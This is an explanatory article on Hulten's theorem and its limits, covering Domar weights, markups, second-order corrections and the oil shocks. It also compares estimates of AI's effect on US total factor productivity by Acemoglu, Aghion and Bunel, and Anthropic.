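# Hulten's theorem and its limits in estimating AI's effect on total factor productivity

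## What does Hulten's theorem say, and why is it true?

In 1978, the economist Charles Hulten showed that in an efficient economy, a small productivity gain at one producer raises the productivity of the whole economy by the size of that gain times the producer's sales as a share of GDP. This result is called Hulten's theorem. Economists use it to break national productivity growth down by industry and to predict how a change in one industry will affect total output. Daron Acemoglu used a version of it to estimate how much artificial intelligence will add to US productivity over ten years. Other economists dispute both the numbers he used and the formula itself.

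### Total factor productivity

Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output relative to the combined inputs of labor and capital. If a country produces 3% more this year with the same workers and machines, its TFP has risen by 3%. Usually the inputs grow too, and growth accounting separates their contribution from the rest. Robert Solow set out the standard method in 1957. It starts with the growth rate of output, then subtracts the growth rate of labor times labor's share of national income and the growth rate of capital times capital's share. The remainder is TFP growth.

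*Total Factor Productivity* (Hulten 2001), a history of the idea, gives official figures for US private business between 1948 and 1996. Output grew by 3.4% a year, labor by 1.4% and capital by 3.7%. These figures imply a capital share of about 35%, so input growth accounts for 2.2 percentage points of output growth and TFP for the other 1.2. TFP grew by 2.1% a year up to 1973 and by 0.3% a year from then until 1996.

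Using income shares as weights assumes that employers pay each input the value of what its last unit adds to output. Labor's share of income then equals the percentage by which output rises when labor grows by 1%. This lets economists use observable prices to infer technical relationships that they cannot observe directly, and Hulten's theorem relies on the same inference. Since TFP growth is a remainder, it also includes measurement errors and whatever the model omits. The economist Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance" in 1956.

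### Outputs that are also inputs

Solow's method treats the economy as one big producer. Real producers sell to each other as well as to households, which makes it hard to add up their separate gains. A bakery's output can rise because the bakery gets more bread out of its own flour and workers, or because a better harvest has made flour cheaper. Hulten's 1978 paper, *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, distinguishes productivity change that originates in a sector from the impact of productivity change on that sector. He compared this to taxation, where the law puts a tax on one party and the adjustment of prices determines who bears it.

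Evsey Domar had proposed in 1961 that economists weight each sector's gain by the sector's total sales divided by GDP, a ratio now known as the Domar weight. Hulten proved that Domar's procedure gives the rate at which the economy's production possibilities expand while labor and capital stay fixed. In symbols:

d log TFP = Σ λᵢ × d log Aᵢ, where λᵢ = pᵢyᵢ / GDP

Here Aᵢ is the productivity of producer i, λᵢ is its Domar weight, pᵢ is its price and yᵢ is its total output, including what it sells to other producers. "d log" means a small proportional change.

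Take an economy with one farm and one bakery. The farm uses only labor and sells 60 of wheat to the bakery. The bakery adds labor that costs 40 and sells 100 of bread to households. GDP counts only final sales, so it is 100. The farm's Domar weight is 0.6 and the bakery's is 1.0. If the bakery becomes 1% more productive, the same wheat and workers yield 1% more bread. If the farm becomes 1% more productive, the bakery receives 1% more wheat, and since wheat makes up 60% of the bakery's costs, bread output rises by 0.6%. When both improve by 1%, output rises by 1.6%.

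The weights add up to 1.6, but no gain is counted twice, because Hulten measures each producer's productivity gain after subtracting the growth of all its inputs, including wheat. The farm's improvement and the bakery's improvement are therefore separate, and each adds to the final quantity of bread. GDP still counts the wheat only once, as part of the bread. Hulten also showed that weights that sum to one give the same total if they are applied to the growth in each sector's final sales once all the gains have worked through the economy. In the example, households buy only bread, so bread makes up 100% of final sales, and it grows by 1.6%.

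The farm's value added (its sales minus its purchases from other producers) is 60 and the bakery's is 40. Weighting the two 1% gains by these shares would give an average of 1%, which misses more than a third of the effect. Baqaee and Farhi (2017), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, use the term "input-output multiplier" for the sum of the Domar weights, which is the percentage by which output rises when every producer becomes 1% more productive. The multiplier is larger when producers buy more from one another relative to GDP.

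### Why the theorem holds

*Hulten's Theorem* (Mukoyama, 2021) gives the short modern proof for an economy where labor is the only input from outside the production system and the total amount of labor is fixed, so GDP and TFP change by the same percentage.

A hypothetical planner knows every technology and assigns workers and goods to make consumers as well off as possible. The planner faces one constraint for each good, which is that consumption plus use by other producers cannot exceed production. The marginal value attached to each constraint is how much better off consumers would be with one more unit of that good. According to the first welfare theorem, a standard result about competitive markets, an economy in which everyone takes prices as given reaches an allocation that solves the planner's problem. Market prices then equal the planner's marginal values.

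If producer i becomes slightly more productive, its output at unchanged inputs rises by yᵢ × d log Aᵢ. Each extra unit is worth pᵢ, so the gain is pᵢyᵢ × d log Aᵢ. Dividing by GDP gives the Domar weight times the productivity change.

This calculation leaves out the adjustments that follow, as prices move, workers change jobs and bakers alter their recipes. The envelope theorem, a result from calculus, justifies leaving them out. The planner's allocation was already the best available, so a small rearrangement of workers and goods has no first-order effect on welfare, just as a small step at the top of a rounded hill barely changes one's height.

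After its 1% productivity gain, the farm can keep all its workers and ship 1% more wheat, which raises bread output by 0.6%. Or it can grow the same amount of wheat as before and release workers who earn 0.6 in wages. If they join the bakery, its labor rises by 1.5%, and since labor is 40% of its costs, bread output rises by 0.6%. The gain is the same either way, so we can calculate it without knowing which use the market will choose.

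Baqaee and Farhi point out that once we observe sales, we don't need to know the shape of the supply network, how easily producers can substitute one input for another, whether returns to scale are constant or decreasing, or whether workers can change jobs. These details help determine sales, but they have no further first-order effect.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof requires an efficient economy. In the standard version, this means that buyers and sellers take prices as given and no taxes or frictions separate prices from costs. *How Do Sectoral Shocks Shape Future GDP?* (Ho, Lashkari and Sarte, 2026) shows that efficiency in production is enough. The economy must be unable to make more of one thing without making less of another, but consumers don't have to choose well.

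The productivity change must also be small. The formula is a first-order approximation that multiplies each change by its initial weight and ignores any shift in the weights, so the error can become serious when the change is large.

The calculation holds the supplies of labor and capital fixed. That suits a measure of TFP, which by definition excludes input growth, but higher productivity usually leads to more investment and so to more output later. In his 2001 history, Hulten recounts his estimate that TFP growth accounted for 34% of US output growth between 1948 and 1966 by the conventional method, and for 64% once he included the capital accumulation it had caused. Ho and colleagues find that the timing of productivity's effects varies widely by industry. About 93% of the Domar weight of US construction reflects effects on future consumption through investment, while about 90% of the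 weight of food and accommodation reflects consumption at the time of the change. Two industries with equal weights can therefore have the same effect on GDP this year but quite different effects over the next three years.

The theorem also compares one equilibrium with another. In an example from *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), a technology that accounts for 20% of spending becomes 10% less productive, and total output falls by 2% after every flow of goods has adjusted. The formula doesn't measure the loss during the weeks when factories are waiting for parts.

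### When markets are not efficient

Many firms charge more than marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. The ratio of price to marginal cost is the markup. With markups, the proof fails at the step that equates prices with the planner's marginal values. Baqaee and Farhi (2017), in *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium*, derived a replacement for the theorem in that case. Their model also covers taxes and financial frictions, which create similar gaps between price and cost.

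Markups change the weights, among other things. Suppose the bakery still sells 100 of bread and buys 60 of wheat, but now pays only 20 for labor and keeps 20 as profit, a markup of 1.25. Wheat makes up 75% of its costs, so 1% more wheat yields 0.75% more bread. The farm's sales are still 60% of GDP, so Hulten's formula gives 0.6%, which is too low. Baqaee and Farhi replace Domar weights with weights based on shares of cost, which correct for markups further down the supply chain.

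Reallocation also starts to matter. Okumura (2026), in *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation*, explains why with a simple case. A worker earns the wage and produces output that sells for the wage times the employer's markup. At a wage of 100, that output is worth 110 at a firm with a markup of 1.1 and 150 at a firm with a markup of 1.5. Moving one worker from the low-markup firm to the high-markup firm therefore adds 40 to output, though no technology has improved. Because the high-markup firm was too small to begin with, even small reallocations have first-order effects on output.

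Baqaee and Farhi accordingly split the effect of a productivity gain into two parts. The technology effect is the change in output when every user keeps the same share of every good and every worker's time. The change in allocative efficiency is the further change in output as those shares move. Its sign depends partly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between goods when relative prices change. In an economy where firms sell directly to households and the elasticity is above one, buyers shift toward the improved product and workers follow. This improves allocative efficiency if the firm's markup is above average and worsens it if the markup is below average. The loss can exceed the technology effect, so that a better technology lowers total output. If the elasticity is exactly one, workers stay where they are. If it is below one, they leave the improved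 firm, and the effects on allocative efficiency reverse.

Baqaee and Farhi applied the split to the United States from 1997 to 2015 and found that better allocation accounted for about half of TFP growth. Average markups rose over the period, mostly because firms with high markups grew rather than because individual firms raised theirs. They call their results tentative. No data exist on which US firms buy from which, so they inferred those links from industry tables. They also took markups from listed companies only and treated markups as the sole distortion. When they averaged markups within each industry, the contribution of reallocation shrank drastically and even changed sign, so the finding depends on differences between firms in the same industry, where the data are thinnest. The finding also describes past growth, when markups and market shares shifted for many reasons, so it doesn't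 mean that Hulten's formula is wrong by half for any particular invention.

The same paper estimates how much output is lost to the remaining misallocation. Removing all markups in 2015, with technology unchanged, would have raised TFP by about 13%, or by 11% to 25% depending on how one measures markups. Arnold Harberger's famous 1954 estimate was 0.1%. Much of the gap arises because Harberger used industry data, which hide differences in markups among competitors. The 13% estimate falls to 8% if buyers switch between rival firms half as readily as assumed.

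Debt can have a similar effect to markups. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) models firms that borrow and have only partial information about productivity. In this model, the theorem fails whenever debt is costly in at least one sector, and a sector with a small Domar weight can matter a great deal for welfare.

Okumura's study of US listed companies in 2015 is the best guide to the size of the error for single innovations. With the allocation of inputs held fixed, an innovation that cuts a firm's costs is worth on average 14% or 26% more to society than the cost saving, depending on the measure of markups. Reallocation can raise or lower this value. When firms compete by choosing quantities, the reallocation effect exceeds a tenth of the innovator's own return for firms that account for 56% of sales. This effect is negative for firms with less than 5% of their market,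 because small firms tend to have lower markups than the rivals whose workers they attract.

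## How is the theorem used to estimate what AI adds to productivity?

To use Hulten's theorem, an economist needs two numbers for each producer: its weight in the economy and the size of its productivity gain. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to tasks instead of producers. A task is a piece of work such as drafting a memo or answering a customer's question. Its weight is its share of GDP, and its productivity gain is the cost saving, the fraction by which AI lowers the cost of doing it. The formula becomes:

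TFP gain = share of GDP from tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Unlike Domar weights, weights based on the wages paid for each task can't add up to more than one, because those wages are part of GDP whether the firm sells to households or to other firms.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The calculation starts with task exposure, the wage-weighted share of work that raters judge AI able to do or speed up. Acemoglu took his estimate from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had people and the language model GPT-4 rate tasks in O*NET, a US government database of the tasks each occupation involves. A task counted as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. Exposed tasks make up 20% of the wage bill. The study based its ratings on judgments of what a model could do and did not time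 anyone at work.

Firms won't use AI for every exposed task, because it costs money to set up and run. Acemoglu assumed that AI would be profitable within ten years for 23% of exposed tasks, which leaves 4.6% of the wage bill (0.20 × 0.23). The 23% comes from Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who studied only computer vision (software that interprets images). It may be too low for language models, because many firms can use the same language model with little preparation, whereas a firm usually has to train a vision system for its own purpose. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, also object that 23% is the share at current costs, and that using it for a decade assumes costs won't fall. Svanberg and colleagues project that the share will rise to about 50% in ten years if costs fall by 22% a year, and to about 80% if they halve every year.

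Acemoglu used 27% for the labor saving on these tasks, the average of two results. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professionals writing assignments and found that ChatGPT cut their writing time by 40%. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed customer-service agents at one company, who resolved 14% more issues per hour with an AI assistant. Aghion and Bunel point out that the agents' gain was 14% in the first month but settled at about 25% after three months. Acemoglu left out a third experiment, in which programmers gained 56%, because he thought its task was too narrowly defined.

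The 27% saving also fits poorly with the 20% exposure figure. Eloundou's raters counted a task as exposed only if AI could cut the time it takes by at least half, yet the calculation uses a saving of only 27% for those same tasks. Either the raters were too optimistic and 20% is too high, or the saving on the tasks they picked is larger than 27%.

Acemoglu put labor's share of a task's cost at 0.535, so a 27% labor saving lowers total cost by 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Even in the slow period from 1973 to 1996, US TFP grew by 0.3% a year. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quoted a figure of 0.71% from an early draft of Acemoglu's paper, which used a labor share of 0.57.

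Acemoglu regards even 0.66% as an upper bound. He thinks writing and customer service are easy for AI to learn because success is easy to recognize. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context, and models have no objective measure of success to learn from. When he assumes smaller savings on these tasks, his estimate falls to 0.53%.

GDP rises by more than TFP because higher productivity leads firms to invest. If capital grows in line with output, the GDP gain is the TFP gain divided by the labor share. With a labor share of 0.57, a TFP gain of 0.53% becomes a GDP gain of 0.93%, and 0.66% becomes 1.16%. Acemoglu's highest GDP estimate, 1.56%, assumes a larger investment boom.

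None of these inputs reflects a model newer than those of 2022 and 2023.

### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel used Acemoglu's formula and kept the labor share of 0.57 from his draft, but changed the other three numbers. They set exposure at 60%, the share of tasks for which AI is profitable at 50%, and the labor saving at 40%. Multiplying the four numbers gives a productivity gain of 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year, ten times Acemoglu's result. Combining the lowest values they found in the literature gives 0.07 points a year, and combining the highest gives 1.24.

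Most of the difference comes from Aghion and Bunel's exposure figure of 60%, which is also their weakest number. It comes from a study by Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues that looked at the abilities each job requires instead of rating its tasks one by one. The figure is a share of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel had to assume that the share of GDP is similar. Two studies that did rate tasks found 18.5% and 19.9%. With 20% exposure and their other inputs unchanged, the gain would be about 0.23 points a year. Their other changes are easier to defend. They chose 50% to allow for falling computing costs, and their 40% is the average of all three experiments, using the later figure for customer service.

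*Miracle or Myth*, an OECD working paper, uses a model in which industries buy from one another and estimates that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) reviewed such forecasts and found that the predicted effect on labor productivity, or output per unit of labor, ranges from 0.1 to about 1 percentage point a year.

### Anthropic's estimate from conversations

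*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025) uses a sample of 100,000 real conversations with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, where both authors work. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and AI reduced the time by about 80%.

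Anthropic then matched the conversations to O*NET tasks. Claude estimated how much of each occupation's time goes to each task, such as the 23% that programmers spend writing and maintaining code. Anthropic weighted occupations by their share of US wages and counted tasks missing from the sample as zero gain. This gave a rise in labor productivity of 1.8% a year for ten years. To convert this into TFP, Anthropic multiplied it by a labor share of 0.64 and reported 1.1% a year.

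This method doesn't require guessing which tasks AI could help with, but it assumes that within ten years everyone who does these tasks will use AI and save as much time as the people in the sample. Those people chose to bring the work to Claude, probably because they expected it to help. The conversations also don't show how much time users spend checking or correcting the results afterward. Randomized trials have mostly found smaller savings, ranging from below zero to 56%, although many tested older models.

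Tamkin and McCrory checked Claude's time estimates against recorded completion times for 1,000 software tasks. The rank correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Claude's result is respectable given that it saw only a title and a short description of each task. But the check did not test estimates of how much time AI saves, which affect the productivity figure just as much as estimates of how long the work takes.

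Anthropic revised the estimate in January 2026, in the fourth report of its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude. The new sample had a million conversations and a million records from businesses that connect to Claude through their own software. Both sets again gave 1.8 points a year. Anthropic then multiplied the gain on each task by Claude's success rate on that task, which lowered the estimate to 1.2 points for conversations and 1.0 for business use. These figures don't yet account for tasks that AI cannot speed up and that hold back the rest. The adjustment treats failed attempts as saving no time, but workers may lose time on them, so the true reduction could be larger.

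The revised estimate also depends heavily on which tasks are counted. The sample of a million conversations includes many rare tasks, and Anthropic counted only those that made up at least 0.02% of conversations. It chose this threshold because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points a year, so the match between the two reports isn't independent confirmation. Counting every task with at least 15 conversations would raise the estimated gain to about 5 points a year.

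The table compares the three calculations, using Anthropic's original figures. The share of affected work in Anthropic's calculation is inferred by dividing the ten-year gain by the average gain per task.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Tamkin and McCrory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work affected | 4.6% | 30% | about 11% |
| Labor saving on that work | 27% | 40% | about 80% |
| Saving as entered in the formula | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.61 |
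| Labor share | 0.535 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 11% |

Anthropic's estimate of the TFP gain is about 17 times Acemoglu's. The larger share of affected work accounts for a factor of 2.4, the larger time saving for a factor of 3, and the higher labor share for a factor of 1.2. The remaining factor of 2 comes from entering an 80% saving as 1.61 rather than 0.80. Aghion and Bunel's estimate is high mainly because they assume that AI will affect a lot of work. Anthropic's covers less work and is high mainly because Claude's estimates of the time saved are very large. Evidence that supports one of these estimates may therefore not support the other.

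### Fractions and logarithms

The theorem applies to small changes. We can measure the time AI saves on a task as a fraction of the old time or as the natural logarithm of the old time divided by the new time, and for small savings the choice hardly matters. For a 27% saving the two measures are 0.27 and 0.31, but for an 80% saving they are 0.80 and 1.61. Acemoglu used fractions, as did Aghion and Bunel, while Tamkin and McCrory used logarithms.

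Suppose a task takes up 5% of all work and AI cuts the time it needs by 80%. If people keep doing the same amount of the task relative to everything else, the saving frees 4% of all work, and output can rise by about 4%. This estimate multiplies the task's share of work by the fraction of time saved (0.05 × 0.80). But people may do more of the task now that it takes less time. If they keep spending 5% of their time on it, they do five times as much of it, and output rises by about 8%. This estimate multiplies the task's share by the natural logarithm of the fivefold speedup (0.05 × 1.61).

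The logarithm is exact in a Cobb–Douglas economy, where spending shares never change. The fraction is close to exact when people don't do relatively more of a task as it gets cheaper. Choosing between them means making an assumption about behavior, and the choice matters a great deal when savings are large. Using the fraction would lower Anthropic's original estimate of 1.8 points a year to about 0.9, while using the logarithm would raise Acemoglu's 0.66% only to about 0.77%.

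### What Acemoglu leaves out

In Acemoglu's estimate, AI raises productivity by taking over tasks or by helping people do them. He expects little further gain from AI improving the machines and software that already do a job without people, because generative AI mostly affects different tasks from those that earlier technology automated.

AI may also create new tasks and products. Acemoglu thinks these could be valuable but doubts that the industry is developing AI to create them. He adds that some new tasks, such as designing algorithms that manipulate people online, will make people worse off even though they can add to GDP.

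Critics attack Acemoglu most for leaving out AI's effect on science, which he set aside because he thought large effects unlikely within ten years. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that he claims to assess AI's whole effect on the economy and then dismisses the most important part in a sentence. According to the essay, productivity growth could double if AI merely let more fields of research make progress by spending more on computing. Aghion and Bunel likewise argue that automating the production of ideas could raise the growth rate permanently, whereas automating existing tasks gives a boost that ends once everyone has adopted AI. They don't estimate how large the permanent increase would be. They note that AI can propose millions of new materials, but someone still has to test them, and nobody knows how long the benefits will take to arrive.

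That uncertainty is a reason to leave science out of a ten-year estimate, but not to treat the estimate as an upper limit on everything AI could do. Anthropic also left science out and named this as a limitation.

The formula could account for faster scientific progress if someone could forecast how much that progress would raise productivity in each industry. New tasks are harder to include because a task that doesn't exist yet has an initial weight of zero, so the formula gives it no value however useful it becomes. Anthropic's newer model, *Scenarios for our Economic Future* (2026), includes new tasks as a separate category.

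### Measured effects so far

US output grew by 2.2% in 2025 while employment grew by only about 0.1%, but this gap is weak evidence of an AI boom. Gaps of at least two points have occurred in nearly a third of years since 1950, according to *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (2026), an Economist article published in The Nightly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve similarly found that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI. They add that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

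Ivan Yotzov and colleagues found similar results when they surveyed nearly 6,000 company executives for a 2026 study. Most reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years.

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) separates AI's effect on demand from its effect on productivity. Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that data center construction had raised US GDP by about 0.3% by November 2026, or 0.6% together with the accompanying stock market boom. These gains come from extra spending, so they don't measure AI's effect on TFP. Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large."

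Furman had given a more specific estimate in July, when he guessed that AI had added about half a percentage point to US labor productivity in total since 2019. He is quoted in Feng Difan (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, a Chinese news report on whether AI has really raised productivity. That gain would be a third to a half of the GDP gain that Acemoglu expects over ten years. Furman thinks perhaps 10% of firms have gained a lot, most have not yet used AI on any scale, and some have become less productive for now because they hired people to experiment with it. In the same report, Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, accepts that AI has raised productivity in some fields but finds no resulting gain in TFP for the economy as a whole. By his calculations, TFP did not drive the growth in US labor productivity in 2024 and 2025, and TFP fell in 2026.

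We can't yet tell from these figures which estimate is right. A gain of 0.07 percentage points a year would be too small to distinguish from the normal variation in productivity growth. Anthropic's figures assume that everyone who does the affected tasks uses AI, and most firms are still far from that level of use.

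## When does the first-order formula go wrong?

Walmart and US electricity producers each have sales worth roughly 4% of GDP, so Hulten's theorem implies that the same loss of productivity in either would do the economy equal harm. Baqaee and Farhi use this comparison in the 2019 version of *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* to argue that the harm can differ when the loss is large, even if sales shares are equal. Shoppers who lose Walmart can go to another store, but factories and hospitals have little to use in place of electricity.

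Dew-Becker (2023), in *Tail Risk in Production Networks*, makes the same point by comparing restaurants with electricity, which is normally a sector of about the same size. US spending on food services and accommodation fell by 40% in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. This was not catastrophic for GDP, but losing 40% of the electricity supply probably would have been.

### The weight changes too

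The theorem is exact for a tiny change from any starting point. We can treat a large change as a long series of tiny ones and add up their effects, as long as we use the weight that applies at each step. The first-order formula uses the initial weight for every step. Baqaee and Farhi add a second-order term, which corrects for the shift in the weight that the change itself causes:

log Y ≈ λ log A + ½ × (dλ / d log A) × (log A)²

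Here A is one producer's productivity and Y is total output, both relative to their starting levels, and λ is the producer's initial Domar weight. The term dλ / d log A is the rate at which the weight changes as productivity rises. The ½ appears because the weight shifts gradually, so its average over the whole change moves only half as far as its final value. If a producer's productivity falls by 20% and its weight rises from 4% to 6%, the first-order estimate of the loss is 0.8% of output (4% × 20%). The second-order estimate is 1% (5% × 20%), based on the average weight.

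Whether the weight rises or falls depends on the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is below one, the goods are complements. When a complement becomes scarce, its price rises by a larger percentage than its quantity falls, so buyers spend a larger share of their money on it. Its weight therefore grows with losses and shrinks with gains, so the first-order formula understates losses and overstates gains. If the elasticity is above one, the goods are substitutes. Buyers move toward whatever has improved and away from whatever has deteriorated, so the formula understates gains and overstates losses. In a Cobb–Douglas economy, where the elasticity is one, the formula is exact for changes of any size.

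### What determines the size of the error

Baqaee and Farhi derive an exact formula for one simple case. Labor is the only input from outside the production system, workers can move freely, and every elasticity of substitution has the same value, θ. The gains are factor-augmenting, which here means that each one makes labor more productive in a particular use. Total output relative to its starting level is then:

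Y = (Σ λᵢ Aᵢ^(θ−1))^(1/(θ−1))

The weight λᵢ is the share of GDP paid to labor in use i, so the weights add up to one. Given these weights and θ, the shape of the supply network doesn't matter, even for large changes. Each weight changes with the productivity of its own use at the rate dλᵢ / d log Aᵢ = (θ − 1)λᵢ(1 − λᵢ).

If workers can't move, the exponents change:

Y = (Σ λᵢ Aᵢ^((θ−1)/θ))^(θ/(θ−1))

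The rate becomes (1 − 1/θ)λ(1 − λ). The table shows how much total output changes under both formulas when productivity halves or doubles in a use of labor with a weight of 4%. The row for an elasticity of one also gives the first-order estimate.

| Elasticity (θ) | Halves, labor mobile | Halves, labor immobile | Doubles, labor mobile | Doubles, labor immobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3.7% | −28.9% | +2.1% | +0.5% |
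| 0.5 | −3.2% | −3.8% | +2.4% | +2.0% |
| 1 | −2.7% | −2.7% | +2.8% | +2.8% |
| 2 | −2.0% | −2.3% | +4.0% | +3.3% |

Strong complementarity between goods causes large output losses only when workers cannot move between uses. Suppose the elasticity of substitution is zero, so the economy needs goods in fixed proportions, and productivity halves in a use that employs 4% of workers. If workers can move, maintaining the original output of every good takes 8% of the original workforce in that use. The economy then needs 104 workers to produce what 100 produced before, so output falls by just under 4%. If nobody can move, output of the affected good halves, and total output halves with it. When goods are substitutes, mobility matters more for gains, because workers can move to the use that has improved.

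Baqaee and Farhi consider immobile labor more realistic for the short run and mobile labor better for longer periods. They tested both assumptions in a model of the US economy built from data on 88 industries. With immobile labor, the model reproduced fairly well how much actual Domar weights moved from year to year, while with mobile labor the weights moved too little. This supports their view of the short run, but the test assumes that only productivity changes move the weights, when shifts in demand also move them.

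The correction also depends on how many goods use an input. Baqaee and Farhi show this with an economy where energy goes into some or all consumer goods. If every good needs energy in the same proportion, consumers can't avoid it by changing what they buy, so only producers' ability to replace energy with labor matters. If some goods need no energy, consumers can switch to those. With an energy weight λ of 4%, mobile labor, and elasticities of 0.5 for producers and 2 for consumers, dλ / d log A is −0.019 when all goods use energy, and the first-order formula understates losses. When only a tenth of goods use energy, each ten times as intensively, dλ / d log A is +0.002, and the formula slightly overstates losses.

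In the 88-industry model, oil and gas has about the same sales as retail trade, but a large loss of productivity in oil and gas reduces total output much more. Nearly every industry uses oil and gas. Oil and gas producers also buy relatively little from other industries, so sending them more supplies can't easily make up for the loss.

Trade between producers adds another source of error, because the input-output multiplier can change. To isolate this effect, Baqaee and Farhi consider an economy with a single good that is also an input into its own production. The second-order rate is then ξ(ξ − 1)(θ − 1), where ξ is the multiplier and θ is the elasticity of substitution between labor and the purchased input. With a multiplier of 2 and an elasticity of 0.5, the rate is −1. A productivity gain of 10% (in logarithms) then raises output by 19.5%, and a loss of the same size lowers it by 20.5%,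 while the first-order formula gives 20% in both cases.

Gains in different uses of labor also interact. When these uses are complements, improving one lowers its weight and raises the weights of the others, so a gain in another use is worth more than it would be alone. If all uses improve equally, these effects cancel, and the first-order formula is exact in the simple case above. If every producer becomes equally more productive in its use of all inputs, only changes in the multiplier can still make the formula wrong.

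### Are industries complements or substitutes?

Baqaee and Farhi conclude from earlier studies that industries are mostly complements, while firms within an industry are mostly substitutes. An industry-wide loss therefore does more harm than the first-order formula implies, but a loss at one firm does less, because customers can turn to its rivals. The reverse holds for gains, so the first-order estimate for an invention can be too low if only one firm has it and too high if the whole industry does.

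Newer estimates support the claim about industries. Gosselin (2025), in *Sector-Specific Substitution and the Effect of Sectoral Shocks*, studied how 66 US industries changed their spending on purchased inputs as prices changed from year to year between 1997 and 2024. The estimated elasticity of substitution between inputs was below one in 62 of them. It was zero in eight industries, including oil and gas extraction. A single elasticity estimated for all industries was 0.29.

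The general pattern is more certain than the figure for any one industry. Gosselin compares these results with those of Poirier and Vermandel, who found a similar common elasticity of 0.22. But for petroleum and coal products they estimate 1.08, the highest of their 32 industries, while Gosselin estimates zero.

The size of the error depends on the exact elasticities. In their main calibration, Baqaee and Farhi set the elasticity between purchased inputs at 0.001 and the elasticity between those inputs and labor at 0.5. When inputs are complements, a bad year lowers output more than an equally good year raises it, so fluctuations reduce average output. With immobile labor and productivity changes accumulated over four years, this loss is 1.3% of output. Raising the two elasticities to 0.2 and 0.6 reduces it to about 0.7%. Gosselin's common estimate is closer to these higher values, so the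 main calibration may exaggerate the error.

### Very large changes

If a change is large enough, the second-order formula fails as well. In the earlier example of a use of labor with a 4% weight, if labor is mobile and the elasticity is 0.5, the weight shrinks toward zero as productivity rises, and total output approaches a ceiling 8.5% above its starting level. The first-order estimate rises without limit, while the second-order estimate peaks when productivity has risen about eightfold and then falls, wrongly implying that further improvement lowers output.

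Dew-Becker finds that the effect of very large losses depends mostly on whether elasticities are above or below one, rather than on their exact values, and on how much of GDP relies directly or indirectly on the damaged sector. In US data, the correlation between this measure of a sector's importance and its share of sales is only about 0.6. Electricity, trucking, oil and legal services rank highest in importance. The high rank of legal services is a reason for caution, because the measure counts whether an industry buys from a sector but not how much, so a minor purchase can look indispensable.

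### The oil shocks of the 1970s

Rapid oil price rises have preceded almost all US recessions, as Marginal Revolution's *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* points out, although the oil industry seems too small to have such an effect. Baqaee and Farhi used the 1970s to see how much of this puzzle the second-order term could explain. The oil producers' cartel OPEC restricted supply from 1973 and again in 1979, when the Iranian revolution disrupted it further. Crude oil rose from $3.50 a barrel in 1972 to a peak of $37 in 1980.

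Between 1973 and 1980, world crude oil production fell 13% below its trend. Spending on crude oil was 1.8% of world GDP in 1972, so the first-order estimate of the loss is 0.23% of world output (1.8% × 13%). By 1979, oil's share had risen to 7.6%. Using the average of the two shares, 4.7%, raises the estimate to 0.61%.

The size of the shortfall depends on how one draws the trend, but the second-order estimate is 2.6 times the first-order one for any shortfall. The rise in oil's share also shows how hard oil was to replace. If the shortfall alone caused the rise, the closed form for immobile resources implies an elasticity of about 0.08, which is consistent with Gosselin's very low estimates for oil-related industries. A loss of 0.61% is modest for such a severe crisis, but Baqaee and Farhi expect the full loss was larger because their calculation leaves out the effects on investment and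 employment.

### Accounting and forecasting

Complements can also slow growth over decades. The economist William Baumol observed in the 1960s that industries with slow productivity growth tend to take up a rising share of spending, which lowers overall productivity growth. Baqaee and Farhi measured this effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, for the United States from 1948 to 2014. They found that TFP rose by 68% using Domar weights updated every year, but would have risen by 87% if the weights had stayed at their 1948 values and each industry's productivity growth had been the same.

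Baqaee and Burstein (2021), in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, found a similar gap for 1947 to 2014: TFP grew 60% using actual weights and 78% using the original ones. Complements may not fully explain these gaps. People may also have spent more on slow-improving services, such as health care, because they became richer or older. If changes in income and taste explain the entire shift in spending, Baqaee and Burstein calculate that welfare-relevant TFP grew only 47%. Their measure values past productivity gains by what people want today, which gives less weight to the rapid gains in manufacturing.

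The 68% figure also comes from Hulten's theorem. Each year's productivity changes were small, and Baqaee and Farhi could look up the weights for each year, so applying the theorem repeatedly gave a good approximation to the total. The theorem can therefore account for past growth even when the cumulative change is large, provided that productivity changes gradually and the weights are up to date. If productivity jumped suddenly, there would be no intermediate weights to use.

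A forecaster doesn't know the future weights. Someone in 1948 who knew how productivity would grow in every industry until 2014, but used the first-order formula, would have predicted aggregate productivity growth of 87%, which is 19 percentage points too high. To do better, the forecaster would also have needed to predict how spending would shift, which depends on how easily buyers can substitute and workers can move.

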